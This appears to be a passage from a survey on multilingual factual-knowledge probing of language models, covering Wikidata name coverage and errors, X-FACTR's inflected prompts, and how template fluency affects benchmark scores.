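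### Famous and obscure entities

Conia and colleagues measured how the availability of names in Wikidata depends on an entity's popularity. They took the entities with a Wikipedia page that had at least 100 views in some language between May 2022 and April 2023, sorted them by views and compared nine languages with English. Even in the most viewed tenth, the gap in name coverage between English and the other languages ranged from 20% to 60%. It was wider in the top half and wider still among the rest, where fewer than 15% of entities had a Japanese or Chinese name. None of the nine languages, which include German, Spanish and French, is low-resource. The 100-view cut-off also excluded the least viewed entities.

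Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, downloaded the entries of 6,505,428 people on 6 August 2026 and counted their labels. Of these entries, 68.2% had a label in German, 62.5% in French, 54.1% in Spanish, 41.5% in Mandarin Chinese, 18.2% in Hindi and 5.1% in Swahili.

The figure for English is exactly 100%, which is hard to believe of a database that volunteers fill in. The query probably returned only people with an English label. If so, the sample leaves out people with labels only in other languages, such as Hindi, and the percentages show how many people with an English name also have one in another language. That is the more useful number for translated benchmarks, since they start from English.

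These percentages limit the questions a benchmark can include. If it drew its people at random from Kronk's set, it could include birthplace questions for at most 18.2% of them in Hindi and 5.1% in Swahili, even if every birthplace had a name in both languages. A question about whom somebody married needs two people's names. If names were missing independently, both would be available for 47% of couples in German, 3.3% in Hindi and 0.3% in Swahili. Married couples are probably often famous together, so the real shares should be higher, but they cannot exceed the shares for one person. The people in LAMA also had to appear in an English Wikipedia summary and are better known than the average person in Kronk's set, which helps explain why mLAMA could include Hindi.

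### Wrong names and missing alternatives

When an entity has a name, the name may be wrong. Conia and colleagues give the example of the footballer Olivier Giroud, whose Spanish entry had "Oliver". To find out how common such errors are, they built WikiKGE-10, a set of checked names in ten languages. For each language, they randomly chose 1,000 entities from the most viewed 10% in that language's Wikipedia. Human graders spent more than 2,500 hours judging every name Wikidata had for these entities and adding valid names that it lacked.

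The graders judged 20% of Wikidata's names to be wrong (4,663 of 23,495), and Wikidata lacked 40% of the valid names. The table below shows both shares for each language. They are calculated on the assumption that the published total of 36,434 names includes the wrong ones, because the 40% figure can't be reproduced otherwise.

| Language | Names in Wikidata | Judged wrong | Valid names missing |
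|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,090 | 10% | 29% |
| Arabic | 2,521 | 13% | 43% |
| Italian | 1,840 | 13% | 45% |
| Korean | 2,136 | 15% | 49% |
| Russian | 2,706 | 19% | 35% |
| German | 2,336 | 21% | 39% |
| Spanish | 2,732 | 21% | 42% |
| Japanese | 2,235 | 22% | 30% |
| French | 2,330 | 23% | 40% |
| Chinese | 2,569 | 32% | 47% |

(The errors listed for the ten languages add up to 4,519 and not 4,663, so one of the published numbers must be slightly off. The overall share is about a fifth either way.)

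English has the fewest errors and the fewest missing names, which matters for any measure that divides by the English score. Arabic names were wrong less often than German or French ones, so a language with a larger Wikipedia doesn't necessarily have more accurate names.

The share of wrong names in mLAMA could be higher or lower than a fifth. mLAMA uses one name per entity, but Wikidata had 2.3 per entity in this sample, so most of the names must be aliases. Conia and colleagues don't give separate error rates for labels and aliases. Some errors are harmless, since a model will probably recognise "Oliver Giroud". On the other hand, the sample contains only the most viewed entities in each language, whose entries many people see and can correct.

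Strict comparison with an answer key taken from Wikidata will reject valid answers more often in Korean, where 49% of the valid names were missing, than in English, where 29% were.

Checking names by hand is the obvious remedy, but at the graders' pace, a benchmark with 10,000 entities would take about 2,500 hours for each language.

### Labels copied from English

Some Wikidata labels for smaller languages aren't in those languages at all. *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (Lignos, Holley and colleagues, 2022) looked at Tigrinya, which more than 9 million people in Africa speak and which uses the Ge'ez script. Wikidata had only 539 Tigrinya labels, 269 in Ge'ez and the rest in Latin letters. Of the labels for people, 36 were in Ge'ez and 245 in Latin letters. A native speaker told the researchers that only the Ge'ez names should count as valid.

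Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of the Canadian Arctic with about 35,000 to 40,000 speakers, had far more labels (25,222), but 97% of them were identical to the English label. Only 429 used the official Inuktitut syllabics. Lignos and colleagues suspect that bots copied labels from other languages.

The third case is Asturian, spoken by 100,000 to 450,000 people in Spain. It had over 5 million labels, more than any language except English, Dutch and Spanish. Again 97% matched the English label, but here a match is much weaker evidence of a problem, because Asturian uses the Latin alphabet and a person called Philip Brown is normally Philip Brown in Asturian too. Of the 5.8 million Spanish labels, 93.5% also matched English. The Asturian total is still suspicious, because so small a community can hardly have written millions of labels by hand.

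Any rule that counts labels treats all of these as names. Suppose a language has real names for 10% of a benchmark's facts, and a bot then copies the English names for another 30%. Coverage rises to 40%, so the language now passes a 20% threshold, although three quarters of its test sentences contain English names. A model may find the English names easier than real ones because it has seen them far more often. Its score and its relative P@1 would then rise without the model having learned anything in the language. Lignos and colleagues warn more generally that copied names can make a task look easier than it is.

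Cleaning the list takes some knowledge of the language. For Inuktitut and Tigrinya, a program could discard all labels in Latin letters. But a program that kept only the most common script in each list would discard the real names in Inuktitut and also in Tigrinya, where Latin labels outnumber Ge'ez ones by 270 to 269. Neither method works for Asturian, because its correct and incorrect labels use the same alphabet. Deleting every Asturian label that matches the English one would remove the correct names of most people.

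### One default name for all languages

Wikidata has since changed the system that encouraged this copying. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add termbox language code mul to reduce redundancy in Wikidata Labels*, a page on the site where Wikidata's developers plan their work, describes how editors were copying the same name into hundreds of language fields, which took huge numbers of edits and filled the database with repeats. The developers added a single field for names that are the same in many languages. Its code is "mul", for "multiple languages", and editors see it as "default values for all languages". The developers tried it on a test site, then introduced it on Wikidata in stages from 2024.

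When an entity has no label in the reader's language, Wikidata now checks related languages (German for Austrian German, for example), then the default field, and finally English. Previously, it went straight from related languages to English.

Editors can now delete a German label that repeats the default label. German readers still see the name, but a program written before the change that looks up only German labels finds nothing. If 700 of 1,000 people had German labels and editors deleted 300 of those as repeats, the older program would show German coverage falling from 70% to 40%, though no names had been lost. A researcher who rebuilt mLAMA with its original method might therefore find fewer facts in some languages than in 2021.

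The developers ran into similar problems with Wikidata's own tools. A plan on Wikimedia Phabricator lists an automatic quality rating that would need updating and a page of entities without labels that might need a new filter. An earlier list of open questions, also on Phabricator, includes search ranking, which depended partly on how many labels an entity had.

Kronk's figures may also be affected, because they seem to count only labels in each language's own field. The default field is meant for people's names, among other things, so some of the 31.8% of people without a German label may have a usable name there.

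A researcher could follow Wikidata's fallback order instead, but this causes the opposite error in languages with other scripts. A program that accepted the default for Hindi would fill nearly every gap with a name in Latin letters, so Hindi coverage of people could approach 100% even though most of the names were not in Hindi. Wikidata's developers considered separate default fields for different scripts but decided against them. Even languages that use Latin letters don't always share one name. Latvian, for instance, respells foreign names to match their pronunciation. It is probably safest to accept default names only in languages that leave foreign names unchanged, and to publish the date of the Wikidata copy along with the rule.

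### What Google documents about its names

Kassner and colleagues don't report how many of mLAMA's names came from Google Knowledge Graph. Google's *about knowledge graph and knowledge panels* puts the graph's size at over 500 billion facts about five billion entities, from hundreds of sources. Wikipedia is a common source, but Google also licenses data on music, sports and television, and takes facts from the people and organisations they concern. The graph could well have names that Wikidata lacks as a result, especially for businesses and entertainers.

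Google's documentation doesn't break the total down by language, but Google Cloud lists 47 languages in which a program can request results, with English as the default. The list includes Basque, Irish and Lao. Swahili, Telugu and Kazakh are missing from both the list and mLAMA. Norwegian is on the list, which makes its absence from mLAMA even harder to explain. Welsh, Latin and Cebuano are in mLAMA but not on the list. If the list was much the same when Kassner and colleagues did their work, the names in those three languages must have come from Wikidata alone.

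Outsiders can't easily audit Google's database because they can only query it, whereas anyone can download a dated copy of all of Wikidata and count the labels. Google's *Method entities.search* describes a search by text or by identifier that returns at most 500 entities, each with one name. By default a project may send 60 requests a minute, according to Google Cloud. At that rate, looking up 10,000 entities in 47 languages one at a time would take 470,000 requests and more than five days, although a program can put several identifiers into one request and Google may raise the limit.

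Reproducing an old result is even harder. Google Cloud's *FAQs for the Pre-GA Enterprise Knowledge Graph API* says that the same query may return slightly different responses as data enter and leave the database. The service has also split into two editions, and Google Cloud's *Enterprise Knowledge Graph overview* says the more advanced one will have additional data, so two researchers who look up the same name on the same day might not both find it. Google now calls its earlier search API "legacy", and Google Cloud's *Migrate from legacy Google Knowledge Graph Search API* says that the replacement uses a different main identifier for each entity.

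Licensing can also make the names difficult to publish. Google Cloud's *Additional Product Requirements* requires users to check whether a licence is attached to each name, and in its example the name falls under the terms of Google's map service. Names without a licence may be stored freely. A researcher would have to check every name before including it in a public benchmark, whereas anyone can reuse Wikidata's content freely.

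### Filling the gaps by machine

Conia and colleagues used WikiKGE-10 to test whether a translation system (Meta's NLLB-200), Google's web search and several language models could supply the missing names. All of them had trouble with names. "Apple" by itself could mean a fruit or a company. An Italian search for the racing driver Niki Lauda also returned *Rush*, a film about him. Language models made the strangest mistakes, especially smaller models on less common entities. One gave "Silvio Berlusconi" as the name of San Cesario sul Panaro, an Italian town.

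The researchers' method, M-NTA (Multi-source Naturalization, Translation, and Alignment), combines all these sources. It first adds Wikidata's short description to the name, so that "Apple" becomes "Apple is an American technology company". The systems translate that sentence, and the program picks out the part that corresponds to the name. M-NTA repeats this from every language in which Wikidata has a name for the entity, and keeps a candidate if at least two other sources produced exactly the same string. The resulting list can also be used to find errors in Wikidata, because any Wikidata name that isn't on it is suspect.

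The table gives average F1 scores over the nine languages other than English.

| Method | Supplying valid names | Spotting wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| Google web search | 28.9 | 45.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 | 57.0 |
| NLLB-200, from English | 41.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4 | 42.0 | 58.1 |
| M-NTA with GPT-4 | 49.3 | 72.9 |

Conia and colleagues publish higher averages for M-NTA, 53.9 and 80.1, but these seem to come from adding up the scores for ten languages, including English, and dividing by nine. With the correction, M-NTA still clearly improves on GPT-4, by about 7 points for supplying names and 15 for spotting errors. The improvement in supplying names varied a lot between languages, with scores rising from 34.6 to 51.2 in Korean but only from 33.7 to 35.2 in Japanese.

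These systems might serve a benchmark better than scores around 50 suggest, because a benchmark needs only one good name for each subject, and the others are useful mainly for marking answers. The graders' lists hold about 3.2 valid names per entity, and a system needs to find all of them to get full marks in the first column, so a program that gave one perfect name for every entity would score only about 48. Conia and colleagues don't report how often at least one of the names was right, which a benchmark maker would want to know. The models also date from 2023, and current ones would probably do better.

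However, names are not really scarce in any of the ten languages, and all the entities were popular. Conia and colleagues expect the systems to do worse on obscure entities. M-NTA also depends on agreement between sources, and there may be few good sources in Tigrinya. The program will accept an English spelling if three sources copy it.

Using a language model to supply missing names could also distort a test of language models. The model will probably get a name right most often when it has read about the entity in that language, and it also knows the most about those entities. The new questions could then be easier than the ones still missing. An invented name could also make a model fail a question about a fact it knows. Someone who speaks the language would at least have to check a sample of the names.

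Another possible source of names is the text of Wikipedia. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, connected 1.7 billion Wikidata statements with passages in 316 language editions, using copies from 1 November 2025. For each statement whose subject has an article in a given language, their program searches that article for the object. One of its methods follows links. If a Swahili article about a singer links to the singer's home town, the link leads to the town's Wikidata number, and the linked words are a name for the town in Swahili, even if Wikidata has no Swahili label for it. Shen and colleagues built FactNet to tie facts to evidence, but a benchmark maker could collect names from it in this way.

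Human checkers judged 92.1% of a sample of matches correct, with 93.8% in the best-supplied group of languages and 88.3% in the worst. When the subject had an article, the program found at least one match for 79% of statements in high-resource languages but only 36% in low-resource ones. It missed many facts that the articles contained, partly because it couldn't read the fact boxes in the smaller editions and partly because articles lacked links. The 200 smallest languages together account for 2.7% of the matches, which is about 81 million passages, or some 400,000 per language on average, though many of these concern dates and numbers, which need no name. Where a bot wrote the articles, as in much of the Cebuano Wikipedia, the names are no more trustworthy than copied labels. This method also can't supply a name for an entity that a language's Wikipedia never mentions.

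## What X-FACTR gained from prompts written for each language

Even a correct name from Wikidata may not fit the sentence around it. The Russian label for Moscow is "Москва" (Moskva), but in a sentence saying that somebody was born there, it becomes "Москве" (Moskve). *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020), published the year before mLAMA, introduced a test whose prompts allow for such changes. It covers 23 languages from 11 families, including Swahili, Marathi and Punjabi, which mLAMA lacks, and smaller languages such as Ilocano in the Philippines. Native speakers wrote the prompts, according to the project page, *X-FACTR: Multilingual Factual Knowledge Retrieval from Pretrained Language Models*.

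### Prompts that change with the name

An X-FACTR prompt marks the grammar that each slot needs. Slightly simplified, the Russian prompt for "[X] was born in [Y]" is:

[X, nominative] родился (masculine) / родилась (feminine) / родилось (neuter) в [Y, essive]

The nominative is the form a noun takes as the subject of a sentence. Jiang and colleagues use "essive" for the form that follows "в" ("in"), which Russian grammars usually call the prepositional case.

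The poets Alexander Pushkin and Marina Tsvetaeva were both born in Moscow. Wikidata lists Pushkin as male, so the program picks the masculine verb "родился" (rodilsya, "was born"). A second program, which has learned word endings from examples, changes "Москва" to "Москве", giving "Александр Пушкин родился в Москве". For Tsvetaeva, the verb takes the feminine form "родилась" (rodilas), giving "Марина Цветаева родилась в Москве". In the test, blanks replace the last word, and the model has to supply the inflected form. A fixed template like mLAMA's would use the same verb for both poets.

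The names of companies, films and rivers have grammatical gender too. In languages such as French and Greek, the program can often infer it from the end of the word. For some kinds of entity, such as cities and countries, it uses a default gender.

To check the results, native speakers of five of the languages read ten completed sentences for each prompt. They accepted 88% on average, with Spanish highest at 97.9%, followed by Yoruba (90.5%), Greek (86.7%), Marathi (82.3%) and Russian (81.9%). Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the errors to prompts that were awkward or that suited only some senses of a relation. In Marathi, however, most of the errors seem to be wrong endings, which appeared in 15.1% of the sentences, while speakers rejected 17.7%. The program had seen few Marathi examples. In Russian it often got the gender of things wrong.

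Jiang and colleagues didn't test a model on the same facts with uninflected prompts, so their results don't show how much correct grammar improves scores.

### Facts chosen without checking for names

Like LAMA, X-FACTR takes its facts from T-REx, but it uses 46 relations and keeps answers of any length. For each relation, the researchers drew 1,000 facts at random, with a higher chance for facts that T-REx had matched to more sentences. They didn't consider whether the entities had names in the other languages, because doing so would have biased the choice of facts.

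As a result, the test is much smaller outside English. It has 45,684 facts in English, 26,265 in Russian, 6,834 in Swahili and 4,053 in Ilocano. Swahili, Marathi and Punjabi each have between 12% and 17% of the English number, which supports the suspicion that they fell below mLAMA's 20% threshold. If Jiang and colleagues had kept only facts with names in all 23 languages, at most 4,053 would have remained. Instead, each language has its own set of facts. X-FACTR also reports plain scores instead of relative P@1, so a gap between two languages reflects differences in both the model and the questions.

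When a question has several right answers, such as which countries America has diplomatic relations with, X-FACTR accepts any answer listed in Wikidata. It also accepts aliases, such as "the US" for America, and ignores capitalization. This avoids many of the cases where LAMA marked correct answers wrong, except where Wikidata lacks an alias.

### Guessing the length of an answer

LAMA's one-token rule would exclude most of X-FACTR. Across the 23 languages, 300,193 of the 397,971 facts, or 75%, have an answer that mBERT's tokenizer splits into more than one token. The share is 59% in English and 99% in Chinese, where the tokenizer treats each character separately.

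A blank-filling model needs to know how many blanks to fill, and the prompt doesn't give the number. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran each prompt several times, with one blank, then two, and so on up to five in English, French, Dutch and Spanish and up to ten in most other languages. For a version with *m* blanks, the model's confidence is

$$v(m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log c_k$$

where $c_k$ is the probability of the token it put in the *k*-th blank. The version with the highest confidence supplies the answer. Their Spanish example asks where Bloomberg L.P. was founded:

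| Blanks | mBERT's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2012 | −1.90 |
| 2 | Nueva York | −0.61 |
| 3 | EE. UU (United States) | −1.82 |
| 4 | Chicago, Estados Unidos | −3.58 |
| 5 | 2012 Bloomberg L.P | −3.06 |

"Nueva York" gets the highest score and is correct. X-FACTR also tried averaging scores over the blanks, as Kassner and colleagues later did, but this lowered the English score on one-token answers from 19.4% to 9.4%. Kassner and colleagues' model chose from a list of real names, whereas X-FACTR lets the model write anything, so a long string of predictable words can probably get a better average than a correct short name.

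Filling several blanks is another difficulty, because mBERT can produce nonsense such as "Barack Obama is a United of president by profession" if it fills them all at once. Jiang and colleagues tried filling the blank with the most confident prediction first, running the model again with that token in place, and repeating until all the blanks were full. The model then revised the answer. This can recover facts that are missed by the simple method of filling all the blanks at once. For the capital of India, the simple method gave "Rajasthan", while their best method for long answers gave "New Delhi".

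One drawback of these methods is that a longer answer may now score higher than a correct short one. Asked which language Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in, mBERT answered "Spanish" with the simple method and "his own words" with the better one. In English the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the score was 13.6% with the simple method and 13.7% with one of the step-by-step methods. In Chinese, where nearly all answers are long, the same change raised the score from 2.5% to 6.8%. The Chinese score was therefore about a fifth or about half of the English one, depending on the method used to fill in the blanks.

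Jiang and colleagues then gave mBERT the right number of blanks, which raised scores by an average of 75% in relative terms, so a score of 4% would become 7%. Part of the gain comes from the hint this gives, since two blanks rule out every one-token answer. Even with this help, scores stayed below 20%. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* also supplied the exact number of blanks when it tested mBERT on mLAMA, so the 1.3% it found in Japanese can't be due to wrong guesses about length. Scores were clearly higher when it accepted answers with extra tokens around them, such as "Delhi, India" for "Delhi".

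*Rewire-then-Probe* (2021) sorts methods for handling long answers into three groups: filling several blanks, as in X-FACTR; generating the answer from left to right; and choosing from a list, as in mLAMA. Today's chat systems generate from left to right and stop when the answer is complete, so they don't have to guess its length in advance.

### What the models of 2020 scored

Jiang and colleagues tested three multilingual models (mBERT, XLM and XLM-R) and eight models each trained for one language. The table gives mBERT's P@1 for 11 of the languages, using the simple method of filling all the blanks at once.

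| Language | Facts | One-token answers | mBERT's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45,684 | 41% | 13.6% |
| Spanish | 37,065 | 36% | 14.3% |
| Russian | 26,265 | 13% | 1.9% |
| Japanese | 25,144 | 5% | 0.9% |
| Chinese | 23,142 | 1% | 2.5% |
| Greek | 13,034 | 6% | 4.5% |
| Bengali | 9,383 | 1% | 1.3% |
| Marathi | 7,877 | 3% | 2.8% |
| Swahili | 6,834 | 42% | 6.2% |
| Yoruba | 4,609 | 20% | 3.4% |
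| Ilocano | 4,053 | 52% | 1.8% |

None of the multilingual models reached 15% in English or Spanish, or 5% in Marathi or Yoruba. These results were poor even then, since BERT had scored over 30% on LAMA. Most of the difference comes from long answers, because LAMA had tested only one-token answers, which are easier. The English-only BERT got 31.2% on X-FACTR's one-token answers, almost the same as on LAMA, and 5.9% on longer ones.

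Jiang and colleagues suggest that languages with more training text did better. This holds for the top-scoring languages, but Swahili scored higher than Russian, Japanese and Chinese, which all have far larger Wikipedias. In Swahili, 42% of the answers are a single token, which may have helped. Ilocano has an even larger share of single-token answers and still scored 1.8%, so short answers help only if the model was trained on enough text in the language.

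XLM-R usually did better than mBERT on other multilingual tasks, but in English it scored only 8.2%. Jiang and colleagues guess that it is good at general patterns and worse at telling individual names apart. *Enhancing Multilingual Language Model with Massive Multilingual Knowledge Triples* (2021) points instead to mBERT's smaller vocabulary and its training on Wikipedia, where the facts come from. Training on Wikipedia can't be the whole explanation, because XLM was trained on it too and scored 9.0%.

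### What the wrong answers looked like

The researchers manually sorted more than 400 of mBERT's errors in English, Spanish and Greek. The percentages below are shares of all answers, including the correct ones.

| Kind of answer | English example | English | Spanish | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Macintosh 128K is produced by *Apple* | 20% | 17% | 12% |
| Repeats the subject | Malin Reuterwall plays with *the Reuterwall team* | 22% | 25% | 25% |
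| Wrong entity | Austria maintains diplomatic relations with *the United States* | 17% | 29% | 19% |
| Uninformative | Switzerland is named after *him* | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| Wrong type | Nin9 2 5ive was written in *the 1880s* | 8% | 6% | 0% |
| Related concept | Christof Lauer used to work in *Germany* | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| Not a word | Randy Newman plays *D.D* | 6% | 8% | 12% |
| Right, but not in the key | Switzerland maintains diplomatic relations with *the Federal Republic of Germany* | 2% | 4% | 3% |
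| Wrong ending | (none) | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Uninformative answers, wrong types, related concepts and non-words make up 39% of the English answers, 26% of the Spanish and 40% of the Greek. Jiang and colleagues note that a list of permitted answers could prevent these, and mLAMA's typed querying later used such lists. A model that can't answer "him" must still choose from the list, though, and may choose the wrong name.

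Wrong answers often repeated the same entities within a language. Greek prompts about places tended to produce Athens, and Spanish prompts gave the flute as most musicians' instrument, much as mBERT's Italian answers were often Italy.

Two of the examples in the table are arguably correct. Austria does have diplomatic relations with the United States, and Lauer, a German jazz saxophonist, has presumably worked in Germany. The key lists other countries for Austria and the town of Melsungen for Lauer. So the share of correct answers missing from the key is probably higher than the 2–4% in the table, even though the key includes all of Wikidata's objects and aliases. Wrong endings were rare, at under 1%, but the analysis didn't include Russian, where endings are a bigger problem.

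### Facts recalled in only one language

Of the facts that mBERT got right, half were right in only one language. Only 3% were right in more than five languages, and in most of those the subject's name contained the answer. English and Dutch shared the most correct answers, with an overlap of 34%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model has memorised largely different facts in each language. For example, mBERT named Tencent as the developer of the messaging service Tencent QQ in Chinese, but answered "QQ" in English. Tencent is a Chinese company, so Chinese text presumably mentions it far more often.

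The conclusion is plausible, but the numbers make it look stronger than it is. If a fact's names are available only in English, a model can get it right only in English, and Jiang and colleagues don't report removing such facts before they counted. Low scores also limit the overlap. If mBERT's right answers in English and Dutch were independent, scores of 13.6% and 12.4% would produce an overlap of about 7%, so the 34% overlap is well above chance. Some of the excess comes from facts that are easy in any language. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* compared right answers in the same way on mLAMA and found more overlap between neighbouring languages, such as Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese.

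Newer models still have this problem. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-2.5-7B, a small multilingual model, four-choice questions about the same facts in 12 languages. It got 54% right in the nine better-resourced languages and 42% in the other three, but it answered only 5.3% of the facts correctly in all 12. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) estimated that if models fully shared their knowledge across languages, accuracy in a model's best language could rise by up to 150% on average.

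### Right answers in English

Jiang and colleagues tried to make mBERT share facts across languages by training it further on mixed-language text, a technique called code-switching. They paired English with each of French, Russian and Greek, and collected Wikipedia sentences that mention entities from the benchmark. In 30% of the sentences, they replaced the names with their equivalents in the other language, so an English sentence might contain "Obama" written in Greek, or a Greek sentence might contain it in English. This gave 560,000 sentences for French, 396,000 for Russian and 129,000 for Greek. During training they hid half of the words in names and 15% of the other words, to focus the training on predicting names.

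For comparison, they trained a second copy of mBERT on the same kind of sentences without any replacements. They scored every model twice, first accepting answers only in the language of the prompt, then also accepting answers in English.

| Prompt language | Model | Prompt language only | English also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Original mBERT | 10.2% | 10.7% |
| | Ordinary sentences | 15.1% | 15.7% |
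| | Mixed sentences | 13.2% | 16.9% |
| Russian | Original mBERT | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| | Ordinary sentences | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| | Mixed sentences | 7.6% | 11.7% |
| Greek | Original mBERT | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| | Ordinary sentences | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| | Mixed sentences | 9.3% | 18.4% |

Training on mixed sentences gave lower scores than training on ordinary ones in all three languages under strict marking, but higher scores in all three when English answers also counted. In Greek, counting English answers raised the score of the model trained on mixed sentences from 9.3% to 18.4%, so it had answered about half of the facts it got right in English. For a Greek prompt meaning "Category theory is part of", it wrote "mathematics", while the original mBERT had written the Greek for "which".

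The original mBERT's score rose by only half a point under the looser marking, so this doesn't mean that half of its missing Greek facts were available in English. The mixed sentences had taught the retrained model to put English names in Greek sentences. The extra training may also have taught it some of the facts, since the researchers chose sentences about the benchmark's own entities. That is the most likely reason ordinary sentences helped so much. Still, the experiment shows that a model can have a fact available and be marked wrong under a strict answer key.

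*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence from a newer model. The researchers tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on 2,862 facts in six languages. They decoded its middle layers as if they were the output, to see which answer was forming. The model answered 21.3% of the prompts correctly. In 21.7% of the failures, or 17% of all prompts, the right answer had appeared in English around layer 21, but the model then wrote something else. No correct English answer appeared in the other failures, so most of the errors had a different cause. When asked to translate the English answers, the model got 56.1% right, which suggests that it could often have written the name it failed to give.

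*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that Llama 3 models mostly replied in English to questions in Chinese or Korean, yet did better than when asked the same questions in English translation. An answer key with only Chinese or Korean names would have marked those replies wrong.

Exact matching can also make a model look less accurate than it is. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put a Hindi sentence in front of 500 English trivia questions, telling the model that the sentence was irrelevant and that it should ignore it. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote 58% of its answers in Hindi script. Of these answers, 148 were to questions it had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence. The researchers read those 148 and found that 120 were still right, such as "Oregon" spelled in Hindi letters. Counting the 120 as correct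 lowered the model's rate of wrong answers from 71% to 47%, compared with 42% without the Hindi sentence. The four other models hardly ever switched script, so exact matching would have made Llama-3.1-8B look uniquely unreliable.

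## What changed when whole sentences were translated

X-FACTR's prompts adapt to each name, but Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how much this helps a model. mLAMA's templates are fixed, so many of its sentences contain mistakes. *Fluent-mLAMA*, a collection of data and code from the University of Zurich's ZurichNLP group, includes a Russian example. mLAMA's sentence for "Sofya Kovalevskaya died in Stockholm" is "Софья Ковалевская умер в Стокгольм". The verb "умер" (umer, "died") is masculine, although Kovalevskaya was a woman, and the city's name lacks the ending that Russian requires after "in". The correct sentence is "Софья Ковалевская умерла в Стокгольме". A Russian reader would understand the faulty version, but researchers disagree about whether such mistakes lower a language model's score.

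### Corrected templates

Kassner and colleagues found little sign that they do. Native speakers corrected the machine-translated templates in German, Hindi and Japanese, then reworded some of them to make mBERT more likely to give the right type of answer. The table shows mBERT's P@1 without an answer list, with the number of changed templates in parentheses.

| Language | Google's templates | Corrected | Reworded as well |
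|---|---|---|---|
| German | 18.1% | 19.4% (6) | 20.9% (18) |
| Hindi | 5.4% | 6.2% (14) | 6.2% (1) |
| Japanese | 0.4% | 0.4% (14) | 0.7% (5) |

The Japanese row is weak evidence, because mBERT almost never produced a correct Japanese name without a list to choose from, however good the prompt was. The German and Hindi gains are 7% and 15% of the original scores, though they look small in points.

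Kassner and colleagues also compared their templates with X-FACTR's hand-written prompts in 14 languages, this time with answer lists. mBERT averaged 24% with Google's templates and 23% with the hand-written ones. The researchers argue that a list prevents many errors in which a model picks a word that fits the grammar instead of the right answer. It can't prevent all of them, since a French template with "en" before the blank still favours India over Mexico when both are on the list.

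Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, reached a similar result with a different set of templates. Their benchmark, mParaRel, has about nine wordings of each relation in 46 languages. It tests whether a model gives the same answer to "Albert Einstein was born in" and "Albert Einstein is originally from". They ran each English template through five translation systems, including Google Translate and Microsoft Translator, and discarded any output that lacked either of the placeholders [X] and [Y]. They kept a translation if at least two systems produced it. They also kept all of Microsoft's translations, which native speakers had judged good in several languages, and added mLAMA's templates.

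Two or more systems had agreed on 60% of the final templates. Agreement filters out errors made by only one system, but two systems can make the same mistake, especially when a template contains an ambiguous English word and no names to clarify it. Fourteen native speakers then reviewed half of the templates in each of 11 languages. On average they rejected 16% and amended 20%, yet the corrections improved accuracy and consistency by only one or two points in a couple of languages. Removing the full stop at the end of the prompts had a larger effect in Chinese, where it raised mBERT's accuracy from 22% to 27%.

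### The same facts as whole sentences

Semenov and Sennrich returned to the question with Llama 2 in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, the study behind Fluent-mLAMA. They used the version with 7 billion parameters and wrote out each fact in up to three ways:

- mLAMA's translated template, filled with names from Wikidata.
- An English sentence with English names, which Google Translate then translated as a whole.
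- The same English sentence, translated by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI that the researchers call ChatGPT. It received the Wikidata names, 20 example translations for each relation and an instruction to use the names given.

A program cut each sentence just before the answer, so that Llama 2 received a text such as "Sofya Kovalevskaya died in". It then added the right answer and up to 50 wrong answers of the same type, one at a time, and ranked them by the probability Llama 2 assigned to each. The score is the share of facts where the right answer ranked first, which is P@1 with a short answer list. The researchers tested 15 relations in four Slavic languages and eight relations in five other languages, without the ChatGPT version. The table gives the scores in per cent, and the fact counts are rounded sums over the relations.

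| Language | Facts | Filled templates | Google Translate | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 6,500 | 51.2 | 58.6 | 54.5 |
| Czech | 3,900 | 57.9 | 67.0 | 61.5 |
| Ukrainian | 4,100 | 48.8 | 52.5 | 49.2 |
| Croatian | 1,900 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 |
| Spanish | 5,000 | 72.5 | 72.5 | – |
| Chinese | 2,800 | 2.0 | 5.9 | – |
| Vietnamese | 1,200 | 58.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Indonesian | 1,900 | 54.7 | 78.6 | – |
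| Danish | 2,900 | 56.8 | 64.0 | – |

The figures can be compared within a row but not between rows, because each language has its own set of facts. Scores were higher with Google's sentences than with the templates in seven languages, and about the same in Spanish and Croatian. The Chinese template score of 2.0% is what random guessing among 51 answers would produce. Semenov and Sennrich suspect that Llama 2's tokenizer handles Chinese characters badly. Much of the small Chinese gain came from sentences in which Google kept a name in Latin letters or added the Latin spelling after the Chinese one.

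The largest gains were in Vietnamese and Indonesian, although these languages have very few word endings for a template to get wrong. The improvement in these two languages came mainly from better wording of the relations, while in Danish it came from correct endings, articles and prepositions. The researchers had expected languages with less training text to gain most, on the theory that mistakes affect a model less in languages it has been trained on more, but they found no clear pattern. For example, Danish and Croatian make up 0.02% and 0.01% of Llama 2's training data, and only Danish gained.

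### One wrong word in Czech

The English word "capital" can mean a city or money. Google Translate had translated mLAMA's templates without any names in them, and in Czech it used "kapitál" (money) instead of "hlavní město" (capital city). The mistake affected two relations, one linking a place to its capital and the other the reverse.

| Prompt in English | Filled template | Google's whole sentence |
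|---|---|---|
| The capital of [X] is [Y] | 52% | 89% |
| [X] is the capital of [Y] | 79% | 83% |

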